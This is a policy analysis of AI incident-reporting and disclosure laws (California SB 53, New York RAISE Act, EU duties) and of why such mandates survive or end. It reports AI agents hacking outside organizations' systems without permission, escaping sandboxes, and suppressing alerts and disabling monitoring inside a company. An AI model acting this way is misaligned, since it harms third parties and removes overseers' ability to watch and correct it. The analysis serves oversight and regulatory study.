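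Suppose that OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20. The three regimes would have worked as follows:

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report required? | No, according to Cal OES | No, because the law starts in 2027; later, the same dispute over the definition | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code |
| Recipient | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
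| Deadline | August 4 | July 23 | July 25 |
| Any report publicly known? | No | No | No |

New York's shorter deadline would not have helped, because its law defines a critical safety incident the same way California's and Illinois's do. The EU's rules fit the facts better, since the Code has a category for cybersecurity breaches that doesn't depend on deaths or a billion dollars in damage. But the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market and largely exclude those still in development. The case for a report is therefore stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, if it was available in Europe at the time, than for the unreleased model. The Commission could not yet impose fines in July. Any report to the AI Office would be confidential, so the absence of a public one is little evidence that none was filed.

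Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Prosecutors would still have had to argue that the risk had increased, but not that the model had been deceptive.

### Other incidents, and what the state learned by subpoena

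Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models, like OpenAI's, had entered other organizations' systems without permission. *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026), in The Indian Express, reported similar intrusions by Google's model. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four of its own cases. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It judged the models' behavior reckless but found no attempt to hide it. Without deception, none of these cases fits the fourth category, even though real companies were hacked.

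The public learned about most of these incidents because companies chose to disclose them. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed much more detail than the few lines SB 53 requires, and it let outside researchers from METR and Redwood study what the agents had done. But it restricted them to an 18-day period from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had investigated the problem.

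Voluntary disclosure also left gaps. Mission Local reported that Reuters later tied OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. In early August, 15 states demanded answers from the company, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026).

California's older laws gave it stronger tools. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*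 (2026).

If that is right, two-thirds of the known incidents were missing from the public record in the first year of a law meant to reveal such problems. The figure comes from one side of a lawsuit, and some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major lab has (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July.

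The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices in general, so a violation of SB 53 could still support the case. Its penalties are smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the state would need to prove 400 violations by one defendant to reach SB 53's maximum for a single violation. But the Unfair Competition Law lets a court order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, while SB 53 provides only for fines.

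The attorney general could also have used other parts of SB 53. A large developer violates the law if it breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about how it follows that framework, whether or not an incident is reportable. The suit makes similar accusations under the older laws, alleging that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive.

Another disclosure more closely matches the wording of SB 53's fourth category. According to Boone's description of the complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did this deceptively during ordinary work, no exception for tests would apply, and only the degree of catastrophic risk would be in dispute. No incident report to Cal OES about it is publicly known. The quarterly summaries on internal use might mention it, but they are also confidential.

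### How the reporting rules could change

Arnold and Llerena think the definition is backward. Officials need a report to find out whether a model deceived anyone or whether the risk has grown, but under the current laws a company has to answer those questions before it knows whether to report. They would require reports of serious failures, such as a model escaping its developer's control, even if nobody was hurt. They would also let agencies ask follow-up questions and adjust the rules.

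A broader duty has drawbacks. Companies run huge numbers of tests, and models misbehave in many of them. If companies had to report every failure, Cal OES might receive thousands of notices it has no staff to read, and companies might test less aggressively to have fewer failures to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send most reports periodically, in anonymized and aggregated form, and report quickly only in the most severe cases. That would address much of the problem, though anonymity would make it harder to hold a particular company responsible.

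*Trust but Verify*, a study of SB 53 by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, also concludes that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, but that the law is still a critical first step. Several people involved in the study have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or Cal OES, so there are now people familiar with its recommendations both at companies that must report incidents and at the agency that receives the reports.

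New York's new office can begin applying its rules in January 2027, when the first annual incident report from California's Cal OES is due. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1 whether to update which models and developers SB 53 covers. That review doesn't include the definition of a critical safety incident, which only the legislature can change. Unless companies have reported incidents the public doesn't know about, that first Cal OES report could count no incidents for a year when several developers' models hacked other companies.

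## Which features go with survival, and how frontier reporting measures up

At least fourteen AI disclosure mandates adopted since December 2020 have enough history to compare. By early December 2026, three had ended or were scheduled to end, and governments had narrowed or delayed several others. In the table, months in force run from the date a duty first applied. "Known use" means public evidence that someone outside the disclosing organizations used the information.

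| Mandate | Adopted | Applied | Months in force | Legal form | Recipient | Known use | Who pays | Support among them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI inventories | Dec. 2020 | Dec. 2020 | 72 | Order, then statute | Public | GAO, reporters, researchers | Federal agencies | White House | In force, narrowed 2025 |
| New York City hiring audits | Late 2021 | July 2023 | 41 | City law | Public, job candidates | Researchers | Employers | Little | In force, weakly enforced |
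| Utah's AI disclosure law | March 2024 | May 2024 | 31 | State statute | Customers | None | Businesses, licensed professionals | Unclear | Narrowed 2025 |
| EU general-purpose model duties | 2024 | Aug. 2025 | 16 | EU regulation | Regulator, business users, public | None | Model developers | Most | In force |
| California training-data summaries (AB 2013) | Sept. 2024 | Jan. 2026 | 11 | State statute | Public | Researchers | AI developers | Split | In force, appeal pending |
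| California frontier reporting (SB 53) | Sept. 2025 | Jan. 2026 | 11 | State statute | Public, regulator | A watchdog group | Frontier developers | Some | In force |
| EU chatbot, deepfake and marking duties | 2024 | Aug. 2026 | 4 | EU regulation | Public | Too early | Providers, deployers | Unclear | In force, marking partly delayed |
| California AI content marks (SB 942) | Sept. 2024 | Aug. 2026 | 4 | State statute | Public | Too early | Large AI providers | Unclear | In force after a 7-month delay |
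| EU high-risk documents | 2024 | Dec. 2027 or Aug. 2028 | 0 | EU regulation | Regulators, deployers | None | Providers | Little | Delayed July 2026 |
| Hospital model cards | Dec. 2023 | Jan. 2025 | 23 | Agency rule | Hospitals | Some medical centers | Makers of certified software | Little | Repealed from Dec. 28, 2026 |
| Federal reports on large models | Oct. 2023 | Jan. 2024 | 12 | Executive order | Commerce Department | None | AI developers | Unclear | Revoked Jan. 2025 |
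| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | Never enforced | 0 | State statute | All four groups | None | Developers, deployers | Little | Replaced May 2026 |
| Colorado's replacement law | May 2026 | Jan. 2027 | 0 | State statute | Affected people, deployers | None | Developers, deployers | Unclear | Not yet applied |
| New York frontier reporting (RAISE Act) | Dec. 2025 | Jan. 2027 | 0 | State statute | Public, regulator | None | Frontier developers | Some | Narrowed March 2026, not yet applied |

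### Legal form, readers and cost

Putting a mandate into a statute clearly helped in one case. Trump could end the developers' reports on his first day because they rested on Biden's order. The agency inventories had also begun with an order, but Congress had since put them into a statute, and OMB kept them partly for that reason. A statute protects a mandate from a president or governor who dislikes it, but lawmakers can still change it, as Colorado's legislature did when it replaced the state's AI Act within two years.

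Whether having readers helps a mandate survive is harder to test, because a mandate has to run for a while before anyone can use the information it produces. The inventories have the most known readers, but they are also the oldest, so their readership may be as much a result of survival as a cause. The hospital model cards had organized, professional readers, and the health department still repealed the requirement.

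AB 2013 has survived so far, but there is little sign that its summaries help anyone. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes the first documents companies posted under the law. OpenAI's was short and general. For example, the company wrote that it also uses synthetic data. Google posted one brief statement for services from advertising to YouTube and Gemini. The paper concludes that a company can publish a disclosure without providing the transparency lawmakers wanted.

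The federal government stopped requiring reports on large models even though they cost companies little. Commerce expected even the quarterly version to take only 5,000 hours a year across all companies. Colorado's legislators also dropped the public summaries, probably one of the cheapest duties in their 2024 law. But the EU kept its duties for general-purpose models, which include testing and security and surely cost developers far more.

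A mandate's cost may matter mainly relative to the value of the market it covers. *Colorado Act Legislation*, a summary by the law firm Taft, reports that many in the technology industry feared Colorado's first law would make companies avoid doing business there. Companies can plausibly threaten to leave Colorado, but a threat to leave California or the EU would be hard to believe.

### Rivals, allies and politics

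Equal coverage doesn't seem to protect a mandate by itself. It would have removed one complaint from makers of certified hospital software, that uncertified rivals could sell similar tools without a model card. But the federal reporting order covered every developer above its threshold, and Colorado's act covered most companies that built or used high-risk systems, and both ended. New York City's audit law is still in force, even though it can apply to one employer and not to another with the same software, depending on how much weight each gives the score.

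The frontier laws, all of which still stand, more often have the support of the companies that disclose. But company support does not reliably protect a rule from being rolled back. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier rules by a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. Licensing is a much heavier requirement than reporting, yet the reporting order lasted less than fifteen months.

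A company can also support a law's requirements but want to end the law itself. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress copy the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then preempt the states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this "reverse federalism".

In the federal cases, the feature that best fits survival is independence from any one president's program. The reporting duty was part of Biden's main AI order, and the health department cited the revocation of that order as a reason to drop the model cards. The inventories began under Trump and continued under Biden, so neither party had to defend the other's idea. Colorado is again the exception, because its act was not part of any president's program, yet the senator who sponsored it led the effort to replace it.

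The last explanation is that disclosure requirements last longer when they are separate from heavier duties. This fits Colorado and the EU fairly well, because lawmakers there mostly cut or postponed disclosures tied to duties to prevent harm. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored Colorado's first act, later said it "was pretty aggressive," according to CBS News.

CSIS finds a similar preference earlier, when legislatures decide what to pass. None of the newer state bills it compared includes the shutdown requirement from California's SB 1047. Earlier versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act included a duty to hire outside evaluators, but legislators removed it. Illinois kept that duty in its frontier law, SB 315, so heavier terms can still pass. Mandates that require only disclosure can also be rolled back. Utah narrowed one, and Biden's reporting duty ended even though it gave the government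 no power to stop a model's release.

None of the seven features separates the mandates that lasted from those that didn't. The features are better understood as protections against different opponents. A statute restrains a hostile president, low cost gives companies less reason to lobby, and organized readers can put pressure on an agency. Colorado's act was a statute, but its most important opponents were companies and the state's own governor, who could work through the legislature.

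### Is a mandate most at risk before it applies?

Colorado's first law and the EU's high-risk duties both changed before anyone had to comply. The fourteen cases allow a rough check on whether this is typical. Thirteen of the mandates had a waiting period between adoption and application, and these periods total about 180 months so far. During that time, governments delayed, narrowed or replaced six of the thirteen. Ten mandates have taken effect, with a combined total of about 220 months in force, and four of those later ended or shrank.

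Mandates appear nearly twice as likely to be rolled back while waiting to take effect, with one rollback for every 30 months of waiting and one for every 55 months in force. But two of the six rollbacks during waiting are debatable. New York's governor and legislators had agreed on the RAISE Act's amendments before she signed it, and the EU gave only older systems extra time to mark AI content. Without these two cases, the rate during waiting falls to one every 45 months, which removes most of the difference.

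The type of rollback differs more clearly between mandates that have taken effect and those that haven't. Lawmakers have usually delayed or narrowed mandates before they applied, and only Colorado's act ended entirely at that stage. The other two mandates that ended had been operating for one year and almost two years. A delay still puts a mandate at risk, because it extends the period in which lawmakers can repeal it without dismantling an established reporting system.

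A short wait before a mandate takes effect gives opponents less time to roll it back. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, while the EU's high-risk duties originally had a two-year wait, which is now more than three years. But three months was enough for SB 53 largely because the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks. A company that has never tested its hiring software for bias would need longer, and rushing it would produce poor documents. Lawmakers can require the simplest disclosures early and the difficult ones later.

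### How much fourteen cases can show

With so few cases, some explanation will probably fit by luck. Take a feature that has nothing to do with survival but that happens to be present in seven of the fourteen mandates. The chance that all three mandates that ended lack it is:

(7 × 6 × 5) / (14 × 13 × 12) ≈ 0.096, or about 10%

If seven such features are unrelated, the chance that at least one fits this well is 1 − 0.904^7, or about 51%. A perfect match between one feature and survival would therefore be weak evidence.

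The cases also influence one another. One change of US president led to two of the three endings. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces Colorado's reversal to concerns about overregulation that also appeared in the federal campaign against state laws and in the EU's delay. If a single shift in political mood explains most of the rollbacks, there are only a few independent cases.

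The mandates have also had different amounts of time in which to be rolled back. AB 2013 and SB 53 have been in force for eleven months. The hospital model card requirement was also intact after eleven months, but the health department proposed repealing it a few weeks later.

Finally, some mandates may survive because they are weak. If only demanding laws provoke opponents, a comparison of survivors will favor features that make a law easy to ignore. Low cost and company support are the most suspect of these features. New York City's audit law scores reasonably well on cost, but few employers publish audits.

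### How the frontier laws score

The same features give a mixed picture of the three main frontier regimes:

| Feature | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU model duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard legal form | Yes, but Congress can override it | Yes, but Congress can override it | Yes |
| Known use | By outsiders, of published frameworks | None yet | None public |
| Low cost | Yes, for developers that already had frameworks | Yes, for developers that already follow SB 53 | No |
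| Equal coverage of rivals | Among large developers | Among large developers | Among developers of systemic-risk models |
| Support from developers | Anthropic early, OpenAI later | Both, for the amended version | Most signed the Code, Meta refused |
| Independent of one administration | Yes, but a federal order targets state AI laws | Yes, but a federal order targets state AI laws | Yes |
| Separate from heavier duties | Mostly | Mostly | No |
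| Waiting period over | Yes | On January 1, 2027 | Yes |

The RAISE Act looks the most exposed to rollback because it hasn't taken effect yet. Its similarity to SB 53 helps, since the companies it covers have already done most of the work needed to comply. But CSIS notes that legislators removed whistleblower protections from the bill, so New York may depend more on companies reporting their own problems. That affects whether the law produces useful information more than whether it survives.

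The EU's duties have the strongest legal form, and lawmakers left them unchanged when they postponed the high-risk rules. They are also the most expensive of the three and include testing and security, which should make them a target for rollback if the pattern in Colorado holds. They may have survived so far because they apply to a few rich companies, most of which had signed the Code of Practice.

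There is little documented use of the reporting under any of the three regimes. Outsiders read the published frameworks. The Midas Project based its complaint against OpenAI on one, and *Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes in developers' safety frameworks. No official is publicly known to have acted on a confidential incident report under any of the three laws, although such action could also be confidential.

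It's also difficult to tell who has to report. CSIS cites estimates from Epoch AI, which tracks large models, that only three models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations as of May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26. By those estimates, SB 53's main duties would have covered only xAI and OpenAI, while the EU's would have covered the developers of all of these models. The real figures are probably higher, because outsiders have to estimate training compute and developers have released stronger models since. A public list of covered developers would settle the question and cost almost nothing.

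California may soon lose its good score for keeping disclosure separate. In September 2026, after the rogue AI incidents, Newsom ordered new safety rules reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state has also passed laws that set standards for independent AI audits. The governor's office calls those standards the first in the country, CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports. On November 18, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight.

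Mandatory standards might protect people better than disclosure, but they would also give developers more to oppose. When Colorado's legislators dropped a duty, they also dropped several disclosures that supported it. California can reduce this risk by keeping its reporting duties in a separate law with their own definitions, so that legislators or a court could remove the standards without ending the reports.

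### Measuring use from the start

The health department repealed the model cards partly because it believed clinicians rarely opened them during care, but it doesn't appear to have counted how often anyone did. When it announced the rule, the department had presented the cards as a way for "clinical users" to get consistent information about algorithms (HHS, 2023), so it was natural to judge them by whether doctors and nurses used them. A frontier law should name all its intended readers at the outset, including legislators, insurers, researchers and companies that buy access to models.

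Cal OES could then log who read each report it receives, what questions they asked and whether anyone changed a decision. It would need staff to do this. Colorado budgeted $46,190 for two-fifths of a position to enforce its new law, so a full-time official on similar pay would cost about $115,000 a year, which is small compared with what the companies spend on safety testing.

Logging use can also hurt a good mandate, because the log may be nearly empty in a quiet year and opponents will cite it. But opponents can claim a mandate is little used even without a log, as the health department did, and supporters would then have no record to answer with. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53's purpose as generating evidence for future policy, and California won't know whether the law is doing that without some record of use.

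### A common format

A frontier developer may soon have to report to California, New York, Illinois and the EU. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that labs can't afford fifty training runs to satisfy fifty states. That argument is strong against state rules that change how a model behaves, but much weaker against disclosure rules, which require no retraining.

Still, a shared form would save work and make the reports easier to compare. It could build on four elements that CSIS found in common across nine frameworks, including six US state bills and the EU Code: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Incident reports would be even easier to combine in the US, since California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way. A company that sent one form to all three within New York's 72-hour limit would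 normally meet the 15-day limits in California and Illinois, though an imminent danger would still require notice within 24 hours.

Common questions would improve more slowly, because the most reluctant government can hold up any new question that four governments have to agree on. Developers may also answer only the common questions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which proposes a list of disclosures about models that companies use internally, acknowledges that developers could treat any such list as a ceiling. Governments could agree on a shared core and let each one add its own questions. This would lose some of the savings but keep a way to fix mistakes, such as a definition that misses a serious hack.

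### Confidential reports

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information private. A detailed account of how a model escaped its sandbox could help an attacker, and a description of unreleased models could help a competitor. To protect such information, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests brief public summaries, redacted reports and secure auditing methods borrowed from other industries. It also says that openness about AI research could intensify competition between labs, but calls the risk minimal if that openness lets regulators and other outsiders oversee the labs better.

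Confidentiality weakens political support for reporting requirements, because outsiders have little reason to defend reports they can't read. Officials also need enough staff to read the reports they receive. Inside Global Tech (2025) notes that California's expert group listed the government resources needed to monitor reports among the likely difficulties of incident reporting.

Regulators can reduce this drawback by publishing what they do with confidential reports. Cal OES only has to publish anonymous totals each year. If it also described the type of failure and the state's response, readers would learn how the system benefits them without learning how to repeat an attack. Because the law covers only a few companies, people might guess which one was involved. That risk is acceptable for serious incidents, but it might discourage companies from reporting borderline ones.

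### Thresholds that officials can change

A fixed computing threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds in a year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take about 7 × 10^25 next year, and a developer could match it without having to report.

According to Inside Global Tech, California's experts cautioned against thresholds based on properties of the developer, such as its number of employees, because these could miss important companies. They thought training computation might be the "most attractive option". SB 53 uses computation, but it reserves most duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which is also a property of the developer. A well-funded start-up with a powerful model and few customers would escape those duties.

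The EU's approach is the most flexible because the AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. Under an earlier version of SB 53, the attorney general would have reported such risks to the legislature, which would have had to pass a new law to cover smaller developers. CSIS calls this process slower but more democratic.

Flexibility also makes a rollback easier. The Treasury secretary used an exemption power to remove more than 99% of companies from the ownership database without any change to the statute. An official who can raise a computing threshold from 10^26 to 10^28 could do the same to frontier reporting in a day. Lawmakers could let an agency lower the threshold but reserve any increase for themselves. As computing power gets cheaper, though, an outdated threshold would cover more and more ordinary models until the legislature acted. That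 seems a smaller danger than an easy rollback, because companies can complain effectively about unnecessary paperwork, while readers may not notice that reports have stopped.

### A federal standard

One federal law could cover developers in every state and end the dispute over a patchwork of state laws. CSIS thinks Congress could pass one sooner by building on what the states have tried. The American Enterprise Institute considers mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

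A single repeal could then leave the country without a mandate. To use invented odds, if each of three state laws had a 10% chance of repeal every year, independently of the others, the chance that a particular law would be gone within five years would be 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The chance that all three would be gone would be 0.41^3, or about 7%. With one federal law facing the same odds, the chance of having no mandate left would be 41%. State laws do face a shared threat from Congress, but several laws are generally harder to remove than one.

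Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) tries to limit that risk in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. Under its proposal, Congress could preempt state frontier laws only if the federal framework met strict conditions, including government-set standards, penalties and independent verification, and only for the specific functions Congress took over. ARI doesn't think developers can set the standards alone. It writes that all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety promises, or found ways around them, in the past two years.

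ARI's conditions would make a federal law more useful but also much harder to pass, since they go well beyond disclosure. A simpler safeguard would automatically restore preempted state duties if the federal agency stopped collecting reports or enforcing the rules. SB 53 already does something similar by restoring California's incident-reporting requirement if the federal standard becomes too weak. Companies would dislike the uncertainty, but they could avoid it by supporting proper federal enforcement.

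### Should reporting duties expire unless they prove useful?

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. The federal inventory requirement has one set for early 2028. The case for adding such clauses to frontier laws is fairly strong. Nobody yet knows which disclosures help, and Singer and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies. The conflict minerals rule shows how long companies can keep filing reports of doubtful value. With an expiry date, supporters have to collect evidence, and lawmakers get a regular chance to delete questions nobody uses.

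But a sunset shifts the political work from a mandate's opponents to its supporters, who have to pass a renewal. Opponents would normally have to pass a repeal, but now they only have to block the renewal, and one committee chair or a crowded legislative calendar may be enough to do that. Companies also have less reason to maintain their reporting systems as the date approaches, so the reports get worse just when legislators are judging them.

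Incident reporting is especially hard to judge in a fixed trial period. If there is a 10% chance of a major incident in any year, a three-year trial has a 73% chance (0.9^3) of seeing none, and a five-year trial has a 59% chance. A well-designed reporting duty would therefore look useless in most trials, although it might be very valuable in the year when something goes wrong.

It makes sense to treat routine documents and incident reports differently. Quarterly summaries and release reports come out often enough that it should be clear within about five years whether readers find them useful, so the requirement to publish them could reasonably expire unless an independent review finds that someone has used them. Incident reporting is better suited to a review clause, under which an outside body evaluates the requirement on a set date but it continues unless legislators vote to end it. A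 review costs money, and legislators can ignore it, unlike an expiry date.

Lawmakers should write the test for keeping reporting duties into the law before the results come in. For SB 53, reviewers in 2030 could check whether Cal OES had learned of any serious incident before the public did, whether a report had led a company or an official to change something, and whether the attorney general had used a company's framework in a case. If none of these had happened after several known incidents, lawmakers should overhaul or end the reporting duties.
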